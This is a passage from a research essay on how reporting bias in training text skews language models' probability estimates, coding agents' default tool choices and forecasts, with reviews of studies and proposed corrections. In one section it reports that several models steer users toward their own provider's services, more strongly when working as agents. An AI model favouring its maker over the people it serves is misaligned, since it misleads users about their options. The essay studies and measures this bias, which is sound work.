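However, the formula doesn't measure optimism. It simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if the two answers are swapped. A model has a Skew of +20 whether it gives success 80% and failure 40% or the reverse. Cho and Koshiyama's opening example has this problem. In it, a hypothetical model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Success is nearly five times as likely as failure by these estimates, but the Skew is −15, which counts as pessimism.

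Cho and Koshiyama report the two averages separately for six models in a smaller run. The "lean" column is P(success) minus P(failure), so a positive number means that the model gave success a higher average probability than failure.

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
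| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models gave a higher average answer for failure than for success. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned further towards failure than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only "pessimistic" model of the six. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro also fit the paper's description of pessimism, which is an average below 50 for success and above 50 for failure. The paper acknowledges that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both answers and is not truly optimistic.

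The five models with positive Skew are better described as giving the two outcomes probabilities that are too high in total. Similarly, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models gave expressions such as "unlikely" and "probable" higher numbers than people do, whether or not the event was desirable. The models' overestimates on Metaculus may come from the same tendency.

The lean column can't show whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic either, because the scenarios have no true answers. Cho and Koshiyama chose situations in which reasonable estimates could range from 20% to 80%, so a model that leans towards failure might be right. They call Sonnet's estimates of failure nearly accurate because the average is close to 50%, but nobody knows that 50% is correct. OptimismBench tests whether a model's estimates are consistent, not whether they are calibrated. A model that gave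 success 90% and failure 10% would have a Skew of zero even if the true chance of success was 20%.

### Base rates, warnings and added details

The inconsistency disappeared when the scenario stated the base rate. On 15 extra items, such as an application to a programme that accepts 25% of applicants, the models gave the stated figure and had no Skew. So they can convert a 25% chance of acceptance into a 75% chance of rejection, and the inconsistency arises when they have to estimate the figure themselves.

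A warning that AI systems tend to be too optimistic had less effect. It lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate from 49.5% to 46.0%. Cho and Koshiyama compare this drop with the model's Skew of +10 and describe it as removing about a third of the bias. But if the average covers both questions equally, a fall of 3.5 points would reduce the Skew by 7, and the starting Skew would be −1 rather than +10. The average may come from a different set of questions.

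The warning is also a poor test of the measure. It told the model that AI systems overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones. A model that corrected for this would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure. If it changed both by the same amount, its Skew would not change.

Small details in the scenario had a larger effect than the warning. Cho and Koshiyama added one encouraging or one discouraging sentence, such as one saying that a startup had kept several customers or that its expenses were rising almost as fast as its revenue. The difference between the two versions averaged 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. None of the 16 models in the main test had a Skew that large. What a user chooses to mention may therefore matter more than the model's general tendency.

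Two smaller tests use the same formula, and their labels are also misleading. When seven models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and its alternative, the two ratings added up to less than 100 for six of them. This only means that those six did not strongly recommend both, but Cho and Koshiyama call it caution. When the models rated the importance of opportunities and risks, the totals were above 100 for all seven. Opportunities and risks can both be important, so the ratings need not add up to 100, but they call the higher totals optimism.

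### How post-training changes the answers

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 models before and after post-training.

| Family | Pairs | Skew before post-training | Skew after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −12.4 to +16.1 | −21.4 to +9.0 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | −33.7 to +1.9 | +7.3 to +21.9 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

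Post-training lowered Skew in every Qwen model and raised it in every Llama model. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's developers put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's on helpfulness, but they did not test this. The largest change was in a small Gemma model, whose two answers added up to 82.5% on average before post-training and 136% afterwards.

Some of the earlier figures are unreliable because models without post-training often fail to answer in the required format. The two larger Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral model only 11%. As in the main test, the changes could come from estimates of success, estimates of failure or both, because Cho and Koshiyama did not publish the separate averages for these pairs.

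Still, shifts this large in opposite directions are good evidence that the Skew in finished models does not come from selective writing alone. A test of 17 models in six languages also supports this. Skew had a standard deviation of 7.2 points between models, but only 1.5 points between languages for the same model. If Skew came mainly from what people write in each language, the languages would probably differ more, although patterns learned in one language can also affect a model's answers in another.

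Plečko and colleagues compared models' knowledge of official statistics before and after similar training and found that some models improved while others got worse. The two results are compatible, because a score that ignores the direction of errors can stay the same when underestimates become overestimates.

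## Default choices in software design

Software is a good test because a model asked for a database, with none named, has to pick one, and researchers can count the picks. The corpus also contains both programs and discussion of them, which should push a model towards different choices. Engineering blogs and conference talks favour new and ambitious systems, so a model that follows them should choose fashionable tools and elaborate designs. If it follows public code instead, it should choose whatever is most common there, and that code includes many plain systems that nobody would blog about, though it leaves out private ones.

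A model's defaults can also be much more uniform than its corpus. Suppose 40% of public programs use one tool for a job and three rivals have 20% each. A model that picked tools in proportion to their use would choose the leading one 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and then rescales them, it would do so 57% of the time (0.16 / 0.28). A model that always took the most probable option would choose it every time. So when a model almost always picks the same tool, that is weak evidence that nearly all the programs in its corpus used it.

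### Languages and libraries in older models

The first systematic count, *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025), is now mostly of historical interest. It tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 525 Python tasks that did not name a *library* (a package of ready-made code). In up to 45% of the tasks where a model used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, the reference solution did not use it.

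A task can have several good solutions, so not all of these uses were mistakes. Each model used 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks, about as many as the 34 in the reference solutions, though Twist and colleagues conclude from the models' counts that they drew on too few.

The researchers also tested which programming languages models choose. They asked each model for the initial code of five projects in which speed or control over memory matters, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly, and repeated each request 100 times. Python, which is easy to write but slow to run, was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). No model ever chose Rust, a language designed for speed and safe use of memory. Programmers write about Rust with great enthusiasm but use it much less than Python, which suggests that the models' choices reflect the code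 people write more than what they say about languages.

When the researchers asked the same models to list the best languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 cases, and Python rarely ranked highly. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that a question about the best language resembles a forum discussion while a request for code resembles the start of a program, so the models may rely on different parts of their training data.

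The models favor Python more than public code alone would suggest. They used it for 90% to 97% of ordinary programming tasks, yet Python did not have the most contributors on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, until 2024. Twist and colleagues suspect that the models' developers put extra Python into the training data or encourage it in post-training. The models' tendency to pick the most probable option could also turn a modest lead into near-total dominance.

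Later studies report more mixed results. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at automated research, reports that the models kept returning to popular libraries even when told to use others. But *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that models differ, with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 recommending more popular libraries than DeepSeek V3.

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) covers 26,760 pull requests, or proposed code changes, made to real projects by coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, and Twist and Zhang attribute this variety to the surrounding projects. But the imports came from 1,832 projects, and an agent that imports a library the project already uses has hardly made a choice. Only 1.3% of the pull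 requests added a new library to a project.

### What coding agents pick now

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (2026), Edwin Ong and Alex Vikati of the research group Amplifying gave Anthropic's coding agent requests such as "add user authentication" in four newly started projects, without ever naming a tool. They covered 20 categories of tools and three Claude models. Of the 2,430 responses, 2,073 contained a clear main choice.

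Some choices were nearly uniform. The agent picked GitHub Actions for automated testing and release in 152 of 162 cases (94%), Stripe for payments in 64 of 70 (91%), and shadcn/ui for interface components in 64 of 71 (90%). In 12 of the 20 categories, the agent often wrote its own solution instead of recommending a product.

Custom solutions made up only 12% of the main choices, although Ong and Vikati summarise the results as "agents build, not buy". They were the most common choice in just three categories: authentication, real-time updates and feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off). A custom solution can also be the simpler option. For example, a feature flag may need only a line in a settings file instead of a subscription to an outside service.

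The agent's choices don't simply follow what has been common for longest. The table compares some of them with the older models' choices.

| Study | Job | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twist and colleagues, models from 2023–24 | Tables of data | pandas, 58% | Polars, 0% |
| Twist and colleagues, models from 2023–24 | Web server | Flask, 88% | FastAPI, 9% |
| Ong and Vikati, Claude Code in 2026 | Managing a web page's state | Redux, 0% | Zustand, 65% |
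| Ong and Vikati, Claude Code in 2026 | Testing | Jest, 4% | Vitest, 59% |
| Ong and Vikati, Claude Code in 2026 | Sending email | SendGrid, 7% | Resend, 63% |

Claude Code mentioned Redux 23 times but never made it the main choice. This seems to reflect fashion more than how widely existing code uses each tool. However, the test projects already used modern tools, and Vitest is built to work with one of them. The newer tools may also be better, or more common in recent code. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in training data.

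The counts have other weaknesses. Claude itself extracted the main choice from each response, so some of the choices are recommendations rather than installed tools. When the researchers checked 50 of the custom solutions by hand, about 80% were genuine. Amplifying also has a commercial reason to make these results look important, because its reports are partly a pitch to companies that sell developer tools. In one report, it warns that a vendor the agent does not pick is "invisible to a growing share of new projects".

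### Differences between agents

A second study, *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026), compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex across 12 categories and five projects. The two agents had the same most common choice in seven categories. It was a custom solution in six of them and Grafana, a tool for viewing logs, in the seventh. Custom solutions made up 33% of Claude Code's choices and 28% of Codex's.

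These shares are higher than in the first study, but the two studies used different categories and counting methods. Ong counted an agent's choice as custom if it wrote working code, regardless of the tools it had mentioned, which probably inflated the custom share.

Claude Code and Codex disagreed most over Bun, an Anthropic-owned program for running JavaScript. Claude Code chose it in 63% of 30 responses and Codex in 13% of 30. For feature flags, Codex chose Statsig, which OpenAI owns, in 27% of 75 responses, and Claude Code never did. Ong included these two categories because Anthropic and OpenAI own tools in them, so these categories don't represent tools in general. He also warns that the gaps don't prove deliberate steering.

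Each agent often mentioned the other company's product without choosing it. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28% of its responses about feature flags, and Codex mentioned Bun in 73% of those about running JavaScript. So both agents can name these products but rank them differently.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, wrote 20 programming scenarios, such as storing files or transcribing speech, that several companies' services could handle. They compared ten models from companies linked to these services with three models that had no such link. Six of the ten chose their own company's services significantly more often than the unlinked models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents, the largest gap rose to 39.2 points.

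Neither general discussion of software nor public code would predict this pattern, unless companies train their models on different text. A company might, for example, include more of its own documentation or reward the use of its services in post-training. Catal and colleagues measured the models' choices but not their causes.

### Size, abstraction and error handling

A program can use a fashionable tool and still be simple, so the claim that models favour elaborate designs needs separate evidence. Developers often complain that models over-engineer. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant, asserts that models add needless abstractions, helper classes and layers of indirection. prosperinai, in *Official Claude Prompting*, makes a similar complaint about Claude Opus 4.5. Neither source counts how often this happens. People rarely post about an agent that wrote a plain function,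 so complaints are subject to reporting bias too.

Size is the easiest property of a code change to measure. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents' code changes are consistently longer than the reference changes people wrote, though a longer change may just contain more tests.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took 7,660 successful changes by 18 models, removed each block of code in turn, and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. They applied the same method to developers' changes.

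| | Repairs to existing Python projects | Longer tasks, mostly new features |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, as a share of the agents' extra edits | 61% | 26% |
| Code, as a share of the agents' extra edits | 21% | 58% |
| Agents' code that the tests needed | 88.7% | 79.7% |
| Developers' code that the tests needed | 86.4% | 78.5% |

On the repairs, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but only 1.09 times as many lines outside test files. By this measure, the agents' code was about as necessary as the developers'. A second check, which also compared how the code behaved, put the agents 4.5 points behind on the repairs, but it favours developers because it uses their changes as the standard.

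The study also provides some evidence about excess error handling. Of the unneeded blocks the researchers checked in the repairs, 89% changed how the program behaved, for example by raising or hiding an error on inputs the tests did not cover. The other 11% were checks that did nothing or repeated an earlier one. The researchers did not count error handling separately, so there is still no direct comparison of how much agents and people write.

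Agents do worse when they start from scratch and keep extending their own code. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 36 programs to write in stages and compared the results with 473 public Python projects. On average, 44% of the lines in the agents' code were redundant or duplicated, compared with 19% in the human projects. Functions with more than ten independent paths accounted for 68% of the complexity in the agents' code and 34% in the human projects.

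The second figure suggests that the agents didn't abstract needlessly. Overly abstract code scatters simple logic across many small pieces, whereas these agents kept adding to functions that were already too long. In one program, the main function Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240. It handled seven settings with almost identical code, and the model never moved the repeated part into its own function.

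The way redundancy was measured may explain some of the gap in redundant lines. Orlanski and colleagues based their 137 rules for redundant code partly on examples of agents' code and complaints on social media, so the rules are likely to catch agents' habits better than people's. The human projects also had different purposes from the test programs. OpenAI's newer models did better than its older ones, with GPT-5.5 at 32% for redundancy and 49% for complexity. Claude Opus, however, got slightly worse on both measures between versions 4.5 and 4.7.

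Smaller comparisons also suggest that models' code is more complicated than it needs to be. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) found that human solutions to programming challenges had longer functions than models' solutions, but fewer paths through each function. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that the most common readability problems in models' code were excessive complexity and redundant comments, while people's code more often lacked explanation.

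By contrast, *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that agents' real pull requests are smaller and more localised than people's, although this may be because people give agents smaller jobs. Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that agents repeat themselves and write convoluted functions, but much weaker evidence that they add unnecessary layers.

### Microservices

Asking models to choose between microservices and a monolith would be the most direct test, because blogs and talks have given microservices so much attention. *Towards a Characterization of Microservice Architectures Generated by Large Language Models* (Pereira, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers gave OpenAI and DeepSeek models written descriptions of two monoliths, a media store and an online tea shop, and asked the models to split each into microservices.

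Without an example in the prompt, OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models both proposed 7.5 services on average. With one, the averages rose to 11 for OpenAI and 11.5 for DeepSeek. Including an example therefore affected the number of services much more than the choice of company did, although the researchers ran each combination only once per system.

The study can't show a preference for microservices, because the models had no option to keep the monolith. Nobody seems to have published a suitable test, which would describe a small business's needs, leave the design open, and count how many separate services each model proposes.

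### Which prediction fares better

The prediction based on code fits the results better overall, and it fits the older models best. Those models chose Python, pandas and Flask in code even when newer tools were gaining users quickly, and even when they recommended a different language in prose. Some of Claude Code's defaults also look conventional. For example, it chose PostgreSQL, a long-established database, in 58% of cases.

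If models learn their defaults from what developers talk about, they should favor newer tools and elaborate designs. Claude Code's choice of some newer tools gives this some support, but the evidence that it favors elaborate designs is weak. Zustand, for example, is newer than Redux but also simpler. A model could have learned to prefer it from blog posts that praise its simplicity, from recent code, or from post-training.

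None of these studies compared a model's choices with how often each tool appears in its training data. To do that, researchers would need a model whose training data is public. They could count how many programs in the data use each tool and how many articles recommend it, then see which count better predicts the model's choices. They would have to count recent projects separately, since a tool can be the most common one in existing programs but rarely chosen for new ones.

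### Post-training, system prompts and existing code

Post-training is a plausible cause of the differences between companies' agents, because the agents probably learned from much of the same public text. It could also explain some of the extra code. If developers reward a model for passing tests, that reward does little to encourage short functions and may encourage code that handles every conceivable error. But none of these studies tested models before and after post-training, as others have done for norms and probabilities.

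The system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, can't explain the older results because Twist and colleagues didn't use one, but it may affect current agents. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss on coding tests. This suggests the models no longer need most of those instructions to write working code, but it doesn't show whether they still choose the same tools.

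*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that an agent's model matters more than the software around it. Two agents built on the same model succeeded or failed together on 85% to 93% of tasks, while agents that shared the surrounding software but used different models did so on only 47% to 88%. But these figures only cover which tasks the agents solved, and two agents can solve the same task with very different designs.

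Instructions can greatly change the style of a model's code. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 which wordy and over-engineered patterns to avoid, redundancy fell from 32% to 21%, close to the human average, and the share of complexity in branching functions fell from 49% to 21%, below the human average. But the share of stages it completed correctly also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), a fuller prompt raised a simplicity score from 48.7 to 60.4, still well below the reference solution's score. In 24% of trials with the shorter prompt, the agent never opened the library it was supposed to use, so some custom code may exist only because the agent did not look for an existing tool.

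A project's existing code has the clearest effect on which tools a model picks. In Ong and Vikati's study, the agent always recommended Vercel for hosting the JavaScript websites and usually recommended Railway for the Python project. Catal and colleagues tested this directly by giving three models a first file that used one company's service, or by naming the company in the prompt. The models then mostly used the same company in later files, even for unrelated jobs, and did so more often when that company was the model's own developer. An early default can therefore determine many later choices, whether it came from the corpus, post-training or the person who started the project.

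## Ways to correct for what was never written

Anyone who knows the reporting rates can undo the skew by dividing the number of accounts of each kind by its rate:

estimated cases of kind x = accounts of kind x / r(x)

In the invented field of 1,000 projects, dividing the number of accounts of each kind of project by the share that gets written up gives the true totals. The 9 accounts of routine successes stand for 9 / 0.01 = 900 projects, the 16 accounts of failures for 16 / 0.2 = 80, and the 10 accounts of novel projects for 10 / 0.5 = 20. Pollsters do something similar when they give extra weight to groups that seldom answer surveys.

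### When the reporting rate is wrong or unknown

The table shows how the estimate changes if someone uses the wrong reporting rate for routine successes but the right rates for the other two kinds.

| Assumed rate for routine successes | Estimated routine successes | Estimated share of all projects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,800 | 94.7% |
| 1% (the true rate) | 900 | 90% |
| 2% | 450 | 81.8% |
| 20% (the same as for failures) | 45 | 31% |

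Getting the rate wrong by a factor of two moves the estimate by 5 to 8 points, compared with the 64-point error in the raw accounts, so a rough correction is much better than none. But someone who assumes that people write up routine successes as readily as failures will still be badly wrong.

Readers can rarely tell from the accounts alone which reporting rate is right. The same 35 accounts could come from a field with 900 routine successes and a reporting rate of 1%, or from one with 45 routine successes and a rate of 20%. To tell these apart, researchers have to compare the accounts with a list of projects from another source, as they did with the Chicago court files.

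A random sample of 100 projects from such a list would give the share of routine successes to within about 6 points, without anyone reading the accounts. Reweighting is more useful when the accounts contain details that the list lacks, such as which methods each team used, or when someone has measured the rates in one field and has good reason to apply them to another. Even then, each account of a routine success represents 100 projects, so one unusual account can distort the result.

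Reweighting also can't recover cases that nobody describes. If another 200 projects in the field had fizzled out without anyone writing about them, routine successes would be 75% of 1,200 projects, but the correction would still give 90%.

### What writers take for granted

A different approach is to infer the ordinary case from sentences that report exceptions to it, such as the ones with "but" that Gordon and Van Durme suggested. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Sentences without "but" can also help. "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. "I hadn't slept in days" even implies a frequency, since it suggests that people normally sleep at least once a day.

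Omissions can also be evidence, and Gordon and Van Durme describe work at Oregon State University that relied on this. Someone who mentions that a woman is a Canadian citizen is unlikely to add that she was born in Canada, but would probably mention her birthplace if it was Egypt. A program can therefore treat silence about her birthplace as a sign that she was born in Canada.

Most of these clues show what is usual but not how usual it is. The sentence about the glass would make sense whether half of dropped glasses break or nearly all of them do. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" implies even less, perhaps only that some pencils are not blue. The clues also reflect the writer's expectations, which may be wrong. A passenger made nervous by reading about crashes might write that the plane flew through a storm but didn't crash.

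Gordon and Van Durme concede that there is no "silver bullet" for this bias, and that text still mentions many more planes that crashed than planes that landed. When Shwartz and Choi tried using sentences in which something expected didn't happen with early models, accuracy mostly fell. Larger models may already learn from such sentences during pretraining, but the effect is hard to separate from everything else they learn.

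Counting how often a claim is repeated can help to remove mistakes, but it is a poor measure of how generally the claim holds. In an evaluation of 480 general claims that Knext had extracted, people found claims that appeared only once less acceptable than those that appeared more often, but repetitions beyond the second appearance made hardly any difference.

### Books for young children

Writers state more of the obvious when their readers don't know it yet. *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* (2022) tested this with 496 books for children aged one to six. The researchers counted how often 4,245 basic facts about 638 things, such as that alligators are green, appeared in these books and in C4, a web corpus. Per word, the facts appeared about five times as often in the children's books. They appeared no more often in books for children of about 12 to 14 than in C4,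 so the effect seems to depend on very young readers.

The researchers then trained BERT further on the books and asked it to fill gaps in sentences about everyday facts. The table shows how often its first choice was right on four sets of questions. The last column shows the results when they trained it on ordinary web text instead.

| Question set | Original BERT | After children's books | After web text |
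|---|---|---|---|
| Basic properties of things | 9.1% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| Statements that people wrote for a test | 32.7% | 37.4% | 35.6% |
| Statements from searches and forums | 13.8% | 14.6% | 11.1% |
| ConceptNet, an older collection of everyday facts | 18.8% | 17.7% | 15.5% |

The gains are small, and ordinary web text produced more than half of the improvement in the second row. But the books had some effect despite taking up only 2 megabytes, compared with 305 gigabytes for C4.

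Children's books have their own reporting bias. After extra training on them, BERT's suggestions for what bears do included "bite", "eat" and "walk", but also "sing", "dance" and "kiss". The books describe what fire and alligators are like, but not how firms store records. For professional practice, the closest equivalent is probably a guide for trainees, which has the same weakness as other manuals. New instructions to caption writers work similarly.

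### Training on failed experiments

In chemistry, researchers have tried adding failed reactions to the training data. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) started with a language model that had learned from about 396,000 patented reactions to predict what a given set of starting chemicals will produce. They trained it further on a narrow class of reactions, using 748 failures and either 22 or 220 successes.

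The researchers compared two ways of training the model. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the model to reproduce the examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes predictions and training rewards the good ones. To decide which were good, the researchers trained a reward model to tell successful reactions from failed ones. The table shows how often each version predicted the right product.

| Successful reactions used in training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
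|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With few successes, fine-tuning did not improve on the original model, while reinforcement learning raised accuracy by nearly four points, or about six more correct answers on a test of 164 reactions. With plenty of successes, fine-tuning worked better. Having ten times as many successes helped much more than changing the training method did.

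The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the failures, because the training method changed too. The failures were also artificial, since the researchers made them by moving one atom in a correct product to the wrong place. In a second test with real laboratory results, reinforcement learning again did better than fine-tuning when successes were scarce, but only slightly. With ten guesses each, reinforcement learning got 44.1% correct and fine-tuning got 42.7%.

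Toniato and colleagues measured accuracy only on reactions that had succeeded. A model could do well on that test while still predicting that every reaction would work, so the study can't show whether failures made the model predict success less often. Lee nonetheless cites it as early support for using failures to correct what models learn about science.

### Estimating which missing cases failed

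Boser, Spies and Glorius (2026), in *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, tested optimism more directly. They used collections in which chemists had recorded every result, good or bad, and predicted each reaction's *yield*, the amount of product as a percentage of the maximum possible. They simulated reporting bias by hiding every reaction with a yield of 20% or less, along with some successes.

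Their correction needs a pool of reactions with unknown results. It works in four steps:

1. Move some of the known successes into the pool, as "spies".
2. Train a program to tell the remaining known successes from everything in the pool.
3. Check what scores the program gives the spies, and set a threshold that most of them exceed.
4. Treat reactions in the pool that score below the threshold as failures, and add them to the training data.

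The table gives the average error of the yield predictions, in percentage points.

| Collection | Successes only | Successes and estimated failures | All results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,955 reactions of a narrow range | 11.1 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| 11,328 reactions chosen for variety | 27.9 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

Hiding the failures roughly tripled or quadrupled the error, and the correction removed 61% of the increase in the first collection and 75% in the second. In two other collections it removed 47% and 33%. Part of the increase comes from having less data, since the successes-only programs learned from 37% and 22% of the reactions in these two collections. But a program trained without any yields below 20% has little basis for predicting one, and more than 71% of the reactions in the second collection had yields that low.

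The method assumes that every success has the same chance, c, of being reported. In that case,

chance that someone reports a reaction = c × chance that it works

The program learns the left-hand side from the data. Its scores therefore rank reactions correctly, but converting them to chances of success requires knowing c, the reporting rate. In the simulation, the researchers controlled which results stayed visible. Real chemists probably report impressive successes more often than dull ones, which would break the assumption.

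The other obstacle is assembling the pool of unreported cases. Chemists can list reactions that nobody has reported because they know which chemicals they could combine. For business projects or medical treatments, the pool would have to come from a register or internal records. Boser and colleagues also used a program that learns from tables of chemical features, not a language model.

Complete records would avoid the need to guess. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence*, a review, recommends electronic lab notebooks and incentives for chemists to publish failed reactions. But complete records may not be enough. *A focus on the use of real-world datasets for yield prediction* (Bustillo and Rodrigues, 2023) discusses a program that did well on systematic laboratory tests but surprisingly poorly on a drug company's historical data. Everyday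 records can be incomplete or inconsistent even when nobody has deliberately left out the failures.

### Giving the model a base rate

A user who has a reliable figure can put it in the question. Cho and Koshiyama's models repeated stated base rates accurately, but most real questions also require combining the base rate with details of the case.

Suppose 1% of a factory's parts are faulty, and an inspection flags 90% of the faulty parts and 10% of the good ones. In a batch of 10,000 parts, it flags 90 of the 100 faulty ones and 990 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged parts, or 8.3%, are faulty. People who ignore the base rate often estimate that a flagged part has a nearly 90% chance of being faulty. *CogBias* cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 made this kind of mistake about as often as people do, and an earlier finding that models do better when the problem gives counts,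 such as 100 parts in 10,000, instead of percentages.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that newer models can get such problems almost exactly right if the instructions lead them through a short step-by-step calculation. Asking for several estimates, a popular alternative, made the answers worse. Also asking for a weight for each estimate raised the average error by another 2.75 percentage points. Combining the same estimates with or without those weights made little difference, so the request for weights must have changed the estimates themselves.

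A base rate given to a model has to come from a reliable source and describe the right group. A figure for all software projects may mislead the model about a team's first project with a new tool. If a registry leaves out small firms, a model that uses its figures will repeat the omission.

### Asking the model to recall a base rate

Often the user has no figure and asks the model for one. Human forecasters start from a *reference class*, a group of similar past cases, and then adjust for what is different this time. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this also helps models, trying 38 prompts with four models from 2024 on 100 yes-or-no questions about events after the models' training data ended.

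They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The four models scored between 0.208 and 0.227. The table shows how some of the instructions changed the score compared with a plain question.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
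|---|---|
| Estimate how many of 100 similar cases would turn out "yes" | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning (update a starting probability with evidence) | +0.030 |

Only the last change was statistically significant in the main analysis, and it made the forecasts worse. In a simpler analysis, the first two improvements were also significant. The researchers then combined the more promising instructions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, but no combination clearly helped.

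Telling the models to start from the historical frequency lowered the average forecast from 45.3% to 42.8%. This would help if the forecasts had been too high, as Spiro found with other questions. But the instruction gives the models no new information. If a model's estimate of the historical frequency comes from skewed text, starting from that estimate will carry the skew into the forecast.

Developers still use the idea. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a system for training and testing forecasting agents, tells the agents to establish the base rate first so that a vivid but unrepresentative story doesn't dominate the forecast. The advice is sensible, but Schoenegger and colleagues' results suggest that the agent should look up the base rate rather than recall it.

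### Combining the model's estimate with local records

*Depth or Description?* (2026) recommends treating a model's probability as a starting point and updating it with real counts. One simple way to do this is to decide how many real cases the model's estimate is worth. If m is the model's estimate, k is its weight in cases, and a check of n real cases finds f failures, then

updated estimate = (k × m + f) / (k + n)

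Suppose a model trained on the invented field's skewed accounts estimates that 46% of projects fail, and a manager treats this estimate as equivalent to data from 10 projects. If the manager then checks 25 real projects and finds 2 failures, the combined estimate falls to 19%. With 8 failures in 100 projects, it falls to 11%, close to the true 8%. A modest number of local records can therefore outweigh a large error from text.

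The same paper has some evidence of where models need this help. Researchers combined the probabilities of four models for 15 attributes of 101 animals and scored them with log loss, which uses the same penalty as pretraining. The models scored about 0.30 when the question named the animal, while a prediction from each attribute's base rate among the other animals scored 0.57. When the question did not name an animal, the models scored 0.76, worse than the base-rate prediction. They predicted the attributes of particular animals well but gave poor estimates of how common each attribute was in the collection, at least partly because they had no information about which animals it contained.

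### Retrieving null results

A model with a search tool can also look for failed studies before it answers. This would help with null results that are published but hard to find, such as those authors leave out of the abstract. Lee's proposed test with different sets of trial records would show how much it helps, but nobody seems to have run it.

Searching can't find results that nobody wrote up. In the TESS experiments, 48 of the 139 studies with clearly strong or clearly null results were null, or 35%. A perfect search of the published papers would give a figure of about 15%. Adding every unpublished manuscript would raise it only to about 16%, because most null results never became manuscripts. A registry that lists studies when they begin would give a much more accurate figure, and registered reports prevent some null results from going unwritten.

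Failed studies also need to be sorted by why they failed. Lee separates badly run studies from sound studies that found no effect, and puts unclear cases in a third group. A model that counted all three as evidence against a treatment could become too pessimistic. Lee expects sorting to improve models' forecasts, but this is also untested.

### An experiment with matched corpora

None of these methods can show whether a model's error came from selective writing or from something else, such as post-training. To isolate the cause, researchers could train identical models on corpora that differ only in their reporting rates.

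An invented field would suit this well, because the models could not have learned about it elsewhere. Researchers would write 35,000 accounts of the field's projects for each corpus and mix each set into the same ordinary text.

| Kind of project | True share | Accounts with equal reporting rates | Accounts with the skewed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine success | 90% | 31,500 | 9,000 |
| Failure | 8% | 2,800 | 16,000 |
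| Novel | 2% | 700 | 10,000 |

After training, they would ask each model what share of projects fail, then have it forecast the outcomes of individual projects and choose a design for a new one. If the first model's estimate of the failure rate were near 8% and the second's near 46%, only the reporting rates or chance differences between training runs could explain the gap. Repeating the training several times would measure the chance differences.

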